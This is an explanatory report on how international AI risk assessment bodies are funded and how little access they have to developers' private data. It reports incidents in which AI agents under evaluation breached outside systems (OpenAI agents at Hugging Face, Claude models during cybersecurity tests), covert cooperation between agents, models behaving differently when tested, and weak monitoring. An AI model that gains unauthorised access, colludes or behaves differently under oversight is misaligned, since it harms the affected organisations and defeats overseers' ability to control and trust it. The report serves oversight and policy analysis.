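# Government funding and access to developer data for international AI risk assessment bodies

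## Which international bodies assess AI risk, and what are they allowed to do?

An international risk assessment body for artificial intelligence (AI) gathers evidence on what advanced AI can do and what harm it could cause, and reports it to governments. Most governments could not do this work alone. The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess those models. The companies that train the most capable models (the developers) also hold unpublished data, such as their own test results, incident records and usage figures. To get this data, an outside body needs either the developer's consent or a law that gives it access.

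Three bodies matter most. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) belongs to the United Nations. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is a separate expert review that the British government supports. The third is a network of national AI institutes, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute that test advanced models. Governments launched all three between November 2023 and August 2025.

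### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. States had already decided on such a panel in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and they adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. An open call for members then drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

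The first paragraph of the UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out almost everything the UN Panel may do. Members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", not as representatives of a government or an employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and must continue to do so if the Assembly appoints them. Each member has also promised, as a UN "expert on mission", to take no instructions from any government or other source.

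These rules reveal ties to developers without excluding the people who have them. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counted four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Some overlap is hard to avoid because companies employ so many of the field's experts, but it means a few members may know things from their day jobs that they cannot tell the other members.

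The UN Panel's task is to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It does this in one summary report a year, which should help policymakers without prescribing a policy. The Panel may also write thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary, form working groups, and "consult informally with external experts". Members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The next annual report will go to a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

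The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on 21 September 2026. The brief dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel concluded that halting the incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents. The Panel can therefore choose a recent event at a named company and publish its view within weeks, without any government's permission. In exchange for that speed, briefs go through less review than annual reports, as Oweke noted.

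The UN Panel is not allowed to cover military uses of AI. The restriction is in the resolution's preamble, not its numbered paragraphs, but the Panel treats it as binding. As a result, the Panel can cover only part of some subjects. The July report lists the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors among the questions on which evidence is thin, but it excludes the same technologies where they concern the military domain. A model that could help a terrorist group could presumably help an army too, but the Panel may write only about its use by the terrorist group.

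The UN Panel's co-chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear member states' views. The Panel's annual report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and others created by the same resolution as the Panel. Unusually, neither forum can change the report, and UN officials, who provide the secretariat, do not review or approve its findings. By contrast, governments approve the summaries that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change writes for policymakers, and they set its rules of procedure through a plenary of all member states. The UN Panel has no such plenary and, as Oweke observed, has to write its own rules. Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, attributed the resolution's vagueness to governments' failure to agree on more detail.

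Governments still have significant control over the UN Panel's mandate. Under the resolution's last paragraph, the Assembly may consider and decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session. That session opens in September 2027, about halfway through the first members' terms. The Assembly doesn't have to take up the question and could leave the terms alone, but the review is the obvious occasion for anyone who wants to widen or end the mandate.

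The resolution does not give the UN Panel a right to request data, and it does not oblige states, developers or other UN agencies to answer the panel's questions. It mentions the private sector by name only once, in the paragraph that encourages donations. It also has no rules on how panel members should store or protect confidential material, which suggests that the drafters did not expect the panel to receive much of it.

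The phrase "existing research" could be read broadly to include unpublished work, such as a safety test that a developer ran and kept private, because the text does not say "published research". On that reading, the UN Panel could use unpublished results that a developer offered, but it could not demand them. Informal consultation is limited in the same way, because an expert who works for a developer may decline to talk or may have signed a contract that forbids it. For its September brief, the UN Panel was free to write about what happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but it had no power to make either company produce log files.

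### The Safety Report

The Safety Report is older than the UN Panel but has a weaker legal basis, since no treaty or UN resolution backs it. It originated at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the United Kingdom commissioned Bengio to chair the work. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

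Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the second edition of the International AI Safety Report as "a synthesis of the existing research", nearly the same words the General Assembly used for the UN Panel. More than 30 people wrote it, and over 100 experts contributed in some way. An advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback on the draft, and the writers had full discretion over the text. The published list of those countries includes China but not the United States. The procedures allow the report to record dissent where experts cannot agree.

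The chair has ultimate responsibility for the Safety Report, so no assembly of states has authority over it. It still has close ties to the UK. The UK AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the British Crown owns the copyright. AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the 2026 draft. Reviewers with inside knowledge can correct mistakes, but they can also notice mistakes and say nothing, and the writers would have no way to tell.

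The 2026 Safety Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects such as bias, copyright and environmental impact, partly to complement the UN Panel's work. The two still overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the UN Panel. The UN Panel's July report also cites the Safety Report as evidence, and both draw mostly on the same published papers. Governments should therefore not count agreement between the two as two independent confirmations.

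### The network of national AI institutes

The third body began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* listed the same ten in July 2026. China, home to many of the leading developers, is not a member.

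Unlike the UN Panel, the members of this network run experiments. In the founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members anticipated joint testing exercises and the sharing of results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate". Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led one joint exercise, which tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States as a participant. The network also writes guidance, such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which covers topics for outside evaluators including how to choose a benchmark, make two evaluations comparable and get a model to show its full capabilities.

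Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, found no formal procedures for admitting members to the network or making decisions, and thought it was better described as a gathering of entities than as an entity. Britain's role as coordinator has since added some structure, but each institute still answers to its own government. In an account of the network's work, for example, the US standards agency NIST (2026) wrote that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

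Each institute decides what it tells the others, which explains the words "as appropriate". Adan and colleagues gave two reasons why an institute might tell them little. Developers often let an institute test their models under voluntary agreements, and they may refuse if they expect it to share the results. Some results also concern national security, such as measurements of how well a model assists a cyberattack. Membership in the network gives a member no powers over developers beyond any it has under its own domestic law.

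Recent promises go a little further. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They recognised the part that NAAIMES can play in making evaluations comparable, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Only four of the network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) signed in their own name. The developers' promise to support independent evaluation applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration sets no penalty for breaking it.

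### Synthesis, testing and inspection

If governments want to know whether a new model would help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, a body that synthesizes research, such as the UN Panel or the Safety Report, collects the published experiments and judges how reliable they are. This takes expertise and time but requires nobody's permission. However, the answer can't be better than the available literature, which for a new model may consist of studies on older models plus whatever the developer chose to release.

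Bodies that test AI models, such as national AI institutes, question the models directly and can produce facts that no paper contains. Anyone can get some access to a model once it is on sale, but testing it before release or with its safety filters switched off requires the developer's cooperation. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing could miss a dangerous capability before deployment.

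Inspection means a legal right to see records, premises or systems without the owner's consent, as a food inspector can in a restaurant. An AI inspector with this right could see the developer's own pathogen tests, including those on versions that were never released, and logs that show whether users have tried to get help with pathogens. The inspector could also compare the developer's public statements with its files, which someone who only reads papers or tests models cannot do. Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report has such a right, and the network has none of its own.

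Inspection is not the best way to answer every question. For example, the UN Panel cannot yet say with confidence how AI will affect employment, and searching a developer's offices would not settle that. But when the missing evidence is in a company's files, more funding for synthesis will not make it available.

The UN Panel depends on voluntary contributions, which states or private donors may give, reduce or stop at will, and on whatever the UN secretariat can spare from existing resources. The General Assembly can bind its members to pay a share of a budget, so it could instead fund the Panel through assessed contributions, which member states owe under a fixed formula. The Assembly cannot order a company to hand over data, so requiring disclosure would take more than an Assembly vote.

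## What do AI developers know that these bodies cannot see?

How much that limit matters depends on what data the developers hold. This data is of roughly six kinds, and each would help answer a different question about risk.

| Kind of data | A question it would help to answer | Who sees it today, besides the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, and how the developer got them | Could this model help an untrained person make a pathogen, and was the test good enough to tell? | Everyone, where the developer publishes; national AI institutes and invited evaluators see some of the rest |
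| Training compute (the computing power spent on training) and training data | Does progress come from more hardware or from better methods? | Invited evaluators, for compute |
| Unreleased models and their use inside the company | Is the strongest model in existence more dangerous than the ones on sale? | Invited evaluators |
| Incidents and near misses | How often do AI agents act against instructions? | Whoever the developer tells, and authorities where a law requires a report |
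| Performance of safeguards | Do the filters against weapons misuse cover every user? | National AI institutes and invited evaluators, in part |
| Usage statistics | What do people actually ask the models to do? | The public sees totals; the developer holds the detail |

Much of what the public learned about these files in 2026 came from one invited evaluator, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access".

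Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, since by METR's own account some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The point about revocation matters even to someone who trusts METR completely, because a government can't plan around access that the company can withdraw at any time.

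### What changed when outsiders read the files

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as low. The public version was redacted, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, though mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. However, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

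The private material therefore changed their view of one safeguard but not the overall rating. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They based it on that one document and worked under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the result, though Anthropic redacted nothing. Still, nobody could have reached the same view of the monitoring from the public version.

METR (2026) had found a similar gap in test results in March. It read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own alignment assessment had not caught. It suspected that more remained undetected, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That information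 was public, and METR would have been less confident without it.

Governments can be secretive about test methods too. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI but was not publishing it. If American officials later announce that a model passed, a foreign government or the UN Panel may not know what the evaluation involved.

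Incidents are even harder to study from outside, because the developer may not know about them either. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while gathering material to share with METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose sabotage risk METR had reviewed in March.

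Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious. So developers hold some records that nobody has read yet, and preparing them for an outsider can prompt the company to examine them.

Public incident databases do not supply the missing information. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (OECD, 2026), is an AI-generated summary based on a news article. A monitor that relies on news coverage can't list an incident that no journalist has heard of. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known about another incident, involving an outside website, for many months before the public learned of it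 in September.

Anthropic's August report also described a safeguard that failed without outsiders noticing. The company runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on its contractors' chats, about 133 million of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outside tester of the public product would presumably have found the filters working. Finding the gap required knowing which groups of users the filters covered, and that information was in the company's own records. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, but it did so in August, months after the gap had closed.

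### The pace of AI research

Private figures can matter even when they are close to the public ones. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. A reader of the public version would have concluded that the speedup was below a factor of two, while a reader of the private version would have said it was about two.

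METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The evaluators had read the private report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Such access does not guarantee that the evidence will be good enough. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also drew on unpublished material, and did not consider the February edition's conclusion adequately supported by the report.

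METR then measured the acceleration itself. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

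The main measurement behind this estimate came from Anthropic's own version of a capability index, on which recent growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. How alarming the trend is depends on which explanation is right, and outsiders who have only published scores will find that hard to determine.

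Other people cannot check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing a method for faster AI research could itself add to the risk. But the UN Panel can now cite the estimate without any means of testing it. News reports can also easily omit the uncertainty. The summary of an Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave the doubling but no range.

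Private data on training compute matters because analysts use compute to work out how fast training methods are improving. Suppose the old methods would have needed 30 times the predecessor's compute to produce a model as good as the new one. If analysts believe the developer used 10 times as much, they will conclude its methods became three times as efficient. If it actually used three times as much, the methods became ten times as efficient, and a rival who learned them could catch up with far less hardware than the analysts expect. METR's staff saw compute data at Anthropic, but an analyst without such access could make this mistake without noticing.

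Assessors could use training data to answer other questions, such as whether a model was trained on the answers to a test. Bot Mutiny does not list training data among the material METR reviewed.

Usage data has the widest gap between the published total and the useful detail. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to UN News (2026). Assessment bodies cannot tell from this total how many users asked for help with a weapon, or which parts of their jobs they now give to a model. A breakdown by task would help the UN Panel answer its questions about employment, though it would still need wage and hiring data from elsewhere.

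### What the UN Panel knew about the Hugging Face incident

The UN Panel's first thematic brief covered a case where nearly all the direct evidence originated inside two companies. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems without a human directing the individual steps.

The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists three kinds of evidence: disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR, and wider research. The list does not include log files or interviews that the Panel obtained itself, so everything it knew about the events came through the two companies or METR.

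METR's part was small in scale. Two of its staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. They had spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR has no legal powers, so it needed OpenAI's consent to investigate.

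Those six days seem to have made a large difference. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought that OpenAI's own technical report mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the most important questions open, and found METR's account far more revealing. This is one commentator's reaction, but it suggests that the Panel's brief would have contained less if OpenAI had kept the investigators out.

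The brief's central finding depends on this kind of access. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, Bengio said that, according to long-standing warnings from researchers, people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, was able to achieve that goal, and ran in an environment that did not stop it. He said all three conditions had now come together in a real system. The capability is fairly clear from the outcome. An investigator can't judge the environment without knowing how OpenAI had set up and secured its tests, or judge the goal without reading what the agents wrote as they worked and knowing how OpenAI trained them. The Panel had to rely on accounts by people who had inside access for both.

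The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it considered that no reliable estimate exists. It also noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Better access to developer data would partly fill these gaps. To work out how often agents misbehave, the Panel would need the number of incidents at each developer and the number of runs in which one could have occurred. Anthropic's search produced something like these figures for one company, but other developers would have to search just as thoroughly for the results to be comparable.

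Even perfect counts would cover only today's agents under today's safeguards. No company's files record the chance that people will lose control of a much more capable system, so no right of access would give the Panel that figure.

The cause of the incident is also disputed. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with a model. They said it set aside the more ordinary question of who built and deployed the system, and what incentives they had to secure it. They also objected to reading the agents' written output as evidence of motives. This criticism is a little harsh, since the Panel's press release named overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. But thezvi, who saw the incident as confirmation of long-standing warnings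 about AI, also complained that OpenAI's report contained little about the company's decision-making and safety culture.

Both critics noticed that evidence about the people was missing, though they disagree about almost everything else. Internal records could show who approved the test environment, what warnings they had received and how they weighed security against speed. Full transcripts would also let the Panel's members judge for themselves how much the agents' written reasoning proves, without having to adopt METR's reading of it.

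### Does a body that summarises research need private data?

Even if all this is true, it may not be the UN Panel's problem. The Panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and reviewers do not normally demand to see researchers' unpublished files. Published evidence has the advantage that anyone who doubts the Panel's conclusion can read the same papers. If the Panel relied on secret documents, governments would have to trust 40 people they could not check. The Panel also finished its September brief without any right to data, less than four weeks after METR published.

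The argument works if published research is a fair sample of what is known. In climate science it roughly is, since researchers can measure ocean temperatures without an oil company's permission. But AI developers own the systems that researchers want to measure, and they produce much of the literature about them. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, gets alarming results in five and publishes the other 15. A reviewer who reads every paper will see only reassuring results and reach the wrong conclusion without having made a mistake.

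In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in the Panel's July report. The Panel warned that many safety assessments come from the systems' own developers. But the critics wrote that the Panel's own claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. Their examples were benchmark scores and the estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete to double. The Panel did not explain how it corrects for the source of such evidence.

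Tucker and colleagues mostly proposed better methods rather than more access. They asked the Panel to publish how it assesses evidence, state its confidence in each finding, and show where members disagree. They noted that the Panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but that in its July report it disclosed only that "no member endorses every point". The Panel could adopt all of these proposals without new powers, and it should, because governments would then at least know which findings depend on a developer's word.

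However, reviewers can correct for a bias only if they know its direction and rough size. Even at Anthropic alone, some reassuring claims held up better than others. METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but agreed that the overall risk was low. If the Panel had been more suspicious of every reassuring claim by a developer, it would have moved closer to METR's view of the monitoring but further from METR's view of the overall risk.

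Some subjects have almost no published research to review. The Next Web reported that by July 2026 Anthropic had an internal model, which it called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Independent researchers cannot publish studies of a model they cannot use. According to *AI explained*, a guide from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), the UN Panel has described a related "evidence dilemma": governments need reliable data before they regulate, but collecting it takes time, and AI changes quickly. Reviewers of published work are even further behind, because they must wait for someone to do the study and publish it.

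The objection is therefore right about the Panel's role but wrong about the evidence it needs. The Panel does not have to search a developer's files itself, and for many subjects, including most of the economic ones, private files would add little. But for incidents, safeguards and unreleased models, someone independent has to see the data before the Panel has anything sound to synthesise. In the Hugging Face case, METR examined the evidence and the Panel synthesised the findings. METR also examined the pace of research at Anthropic, but the company then removed most of the best evidence. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal, which matters because a panel that knows evidence is missing can at least lower its confidence.

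In both cases the developer decided whether to give outsiders access. Countries with no national AI institute or leading developer of their own are the most vulnerable to that decision. According to UNRIC, many developing countries depend on technologies they cannot build, inspect or audit, and for some the Panel's reports may be the only expert assessment available.

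## Who pays for the assessments now, and what follows from that?

The UN Panel depends on others agreeing to provide its funding as well as its evidence. The UN General Assembly created the Panel without giving it a new budget. In paragraph 10 of resolution 79/325, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates", using staff from across the UN system. In paragraph 11, it encouraged states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to support the Panel through voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency".

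Paragraph 11 suggests one use for the money, helping people from developing countries travel to meetings. The only safeguard on donations in these two paragraphs is publicity. Paragraph 11 doesn't exclude any kind of donor or limit the share of the money that may come from one donor, so a developer could pay for the Panel that assesses its models.

### How the publicity rule entered the text

Negotiators added that safeguard, the publicity rule, in the UN General Assembly's third revised draft, on 24 June 2025. The second revision, earlier that month, invited voluntary contributions from the same list of donors but would have let them stay secret. Negotiators kept the rule unchanged in the fourth revision, on 17 July, and in the final text.

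The third revision also required candidates for membership to disclose conflicts of interest, which the earlier draft had only encouraged. But negotiators dropped the earlier draft's reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts at the same time. The final text still covers interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", so it includes potential conflicts, but it is less clear whether it includes merely perceived ones.

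Both changes fit Oweke's account of the negotiations. Governments disagreed about how independent the Panel should be from governments, but they widely agreed that it needed protection from big technology companies.

The negotiators did not specify what "made public" means, and the rule does not set a deadline or mention amounts or conditions. A contribution is a sum of money or a service, so a list of donors' names seems not to satisfy the wording, though a UN lawyer could probably argue otherwise.

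### The UN Panel's donors and staff

The UN has published only the names of donors to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On the last page of the Panel's July 2026 preliminary report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund, for "financial and in-kind contributions", and says the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. The page gives no amounts and does not separate cash from in-kind contributions.

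This acknowledgement is probably close to the truth, though acknowledgements tend to exaggerate. If existing UN resources had been enough, the secretariat would not have needed two people for fundraising and logistics.

The same page lists 21 secretariat staff. Nine, including the coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Another nine, listed as rapporteurs, came from five other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The last three, from the United Nations University, helped with drafting and editing. These three answer to the Panel on the text's content and to the university on administrative matters. All this staff time is itself a large contribution, but the UN bodies that provided it are not listed among the donors.

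According to Oweke, member states did not want to give the secretariat to the digital office and preferred to draw on expertise across the UN. Oweke wrote that UN bodies compete for a shrinking pot of donor money, fight over mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own. The digital office coordinates the secretariat anyway, so it raises money for the Panel while also having to fund its own work and maintain its own relations with the same governments.

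Neither the resolution nor the FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions pay for the 40 members. If their employers, some of which are large American technology companies, cover the time they spend on the Panel, those employers are also subsidising it. Even a complete list of donors and amounts would not show this support.

### The Secretary-General's answer

The problem with "existing resources" was obvious before the Panel had any members. When Secretary-General António Guterres presented the 40 candidates on 4 February 2026, a South African journalist quoted paragraph 10 and objected that "there are no resources". The UN was then talking about running out of money in July, when the Panel's first report was due.

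In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres said there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" because the panel's purpose was of global interest. He also expected member states to pay their dues and to change the UN's financial rules so that it could keep operating. When asked why the United States would pay, he said that "obligations are obligations".

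The first part of this answer was right, at least for the first report, since the Panel found four donors and published on time. But the next report is a bigger job. The United Nations (2026) described it as the Panel's first comprehensive report, due in 2027, and none of the four donors is obliged to pay for it. The second part of the answer concerned dues, which states owe to the UN as a whole. Even if every state paid in full, the resolution would not reserve any of that money for the Panel.

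The United States is an unlikely donor. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quoted an American representative, Lovelace, as saying that Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. Lovelace also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. Under voluntary funding, a government with these objections can decline to contribute.

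Like the United States, China is not on the list of donors. This helps the Panel's independence in one way, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Germany, Japan and Spain have AI industries of their own, but they have less reason than the United States or China to protect the companies the Panel writes about most. But the Panel has to manage without funding from two of the governments that could most easily provide it.

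### What Britain pays for the Safety Report

The Safety Report has a simpler arrangement, in which the British government runs the secretariat and pays for the outside work. Some of the prices are public. Mila received a £200,000 contract for the interim and first editions, according to a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024). The price rose to £720,000 for the second edition, for work between June 2025 and March 2026 (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025). DSIT also bought translation for up to £62,820 (DSIT, 2025).

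These contracts total £982,820 over about two years. The true cost is higher, because that figure leaves out the British officials who run the secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute. The contracts still give a rough idea of what a body that synthesises research has to buy. The second Mila contract, for example, covered hiring and paying the specialist writers, along with designers, proofreaders and copyeditors.

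DSIT chose Mila without a competition. It explained in its April 2025 notice that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as chair, and that employing them through his own institute would achieve this. The reason is sensible, but it also means that a government paid an institute because its founder chaired the project, and conflict-of-interest rules exist to check this kind of arrangement.

DSIT prepared a conflicts assessment, but the government has not published it, as Kahl (2026) noted in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a blog post on Bengio's overlapping roles. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that an assessment exists.

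Kahl also raised the case of LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. It won a British research grant of up to £697,756 from a programme whose advisory board includes Bengio. The government said the board has no role in choosing who gets grants, but did not answer a question about which interests board members had declared. Kahl presented these as questions for the institutions and made no allegation against Bengio.

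Even so, British procurement notices have revealed more about money than the General Assembly's promise of "full transparency" has so far.

Britain's support is also meant to be temporary. In January 2025, the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* announced that Britain would provide the secretariat until governments agreed on a suitable long-term international home. More than a year later, a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* still described the UK as the secretariat.

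The larger Mila contract was due to end in March 2026, and Kahl found no record of a renewal of Bengio's term as chair after that month. Then a new British administration disbanded DSIT. In July, Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that the closure had put ministers under pressure to clarify the funding of AI and science. The Safety Report may well survive, but a reorganisation in London can put its future in doubt even though more than 30 countries have backed it.

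### Is there evidence that donors influence the UN Panel?

A week after the Panel's July report, Tucker and colleagues complained that it named the funders but left out the amounts, the conditions and the members' individual declarations of interest. They found it awkward that the Panel warns about AI power being concentrated in a few rich countries and firms while relying on three high-income governments and a private fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth". They also said that the missing information "is not evidence of capture".

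How much the Panel relies on any one donor depends on the amounts given, which the published list doesn't show. If the four donors gave $1 million each, the Panel would lose a quarter of its donated money if one left. But if one gave $3.4 million and the other three gave $200,000 each, the largest donor could withdraw 85% of the money, and the Panel would have much more reason to worry about offending that donor.

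*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in September by the British news outlet Byline Times, reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. The article appeared four days after the Panel's brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

A Panel member with a conflict of interest can still write exactly what the evidence supports, so the UN's acknowledgement is not an admission of wrongdoing. A tie to someone who funded a developer is also weaker than a payment from the developer itself. Evidence of influence would be, for example, a grant letter that set the topic of a brief, or a draft that the Panel softened after a donor complained. Neither Ahmed's central claim nor the criticism by Tucker and colleagues involves evidence of this kind.

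The Panel's publications do not settle whether its donors influence it, because the same publication can suit one donor and not another. An investor in OpenAI would hardly have welcomed the Panel's brief on the incident, but a philanthropist who fears an AI catastrophe might have. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the July report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the Panel's best-known members study. They did not doubt those members' integrity. Experts usually write about what they think is important, and the Panel would probably have had similar priorities with different donors.

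States can raise conflicts of interest for political reasons too. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine abstained from the vote on the members because of a potential conflict involving the Russian nominee. Ukraine's delegate said the nominee managed a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine is at war with Russia and had other reasons to object, but a published declaration of interests would have let other governments check the claim.

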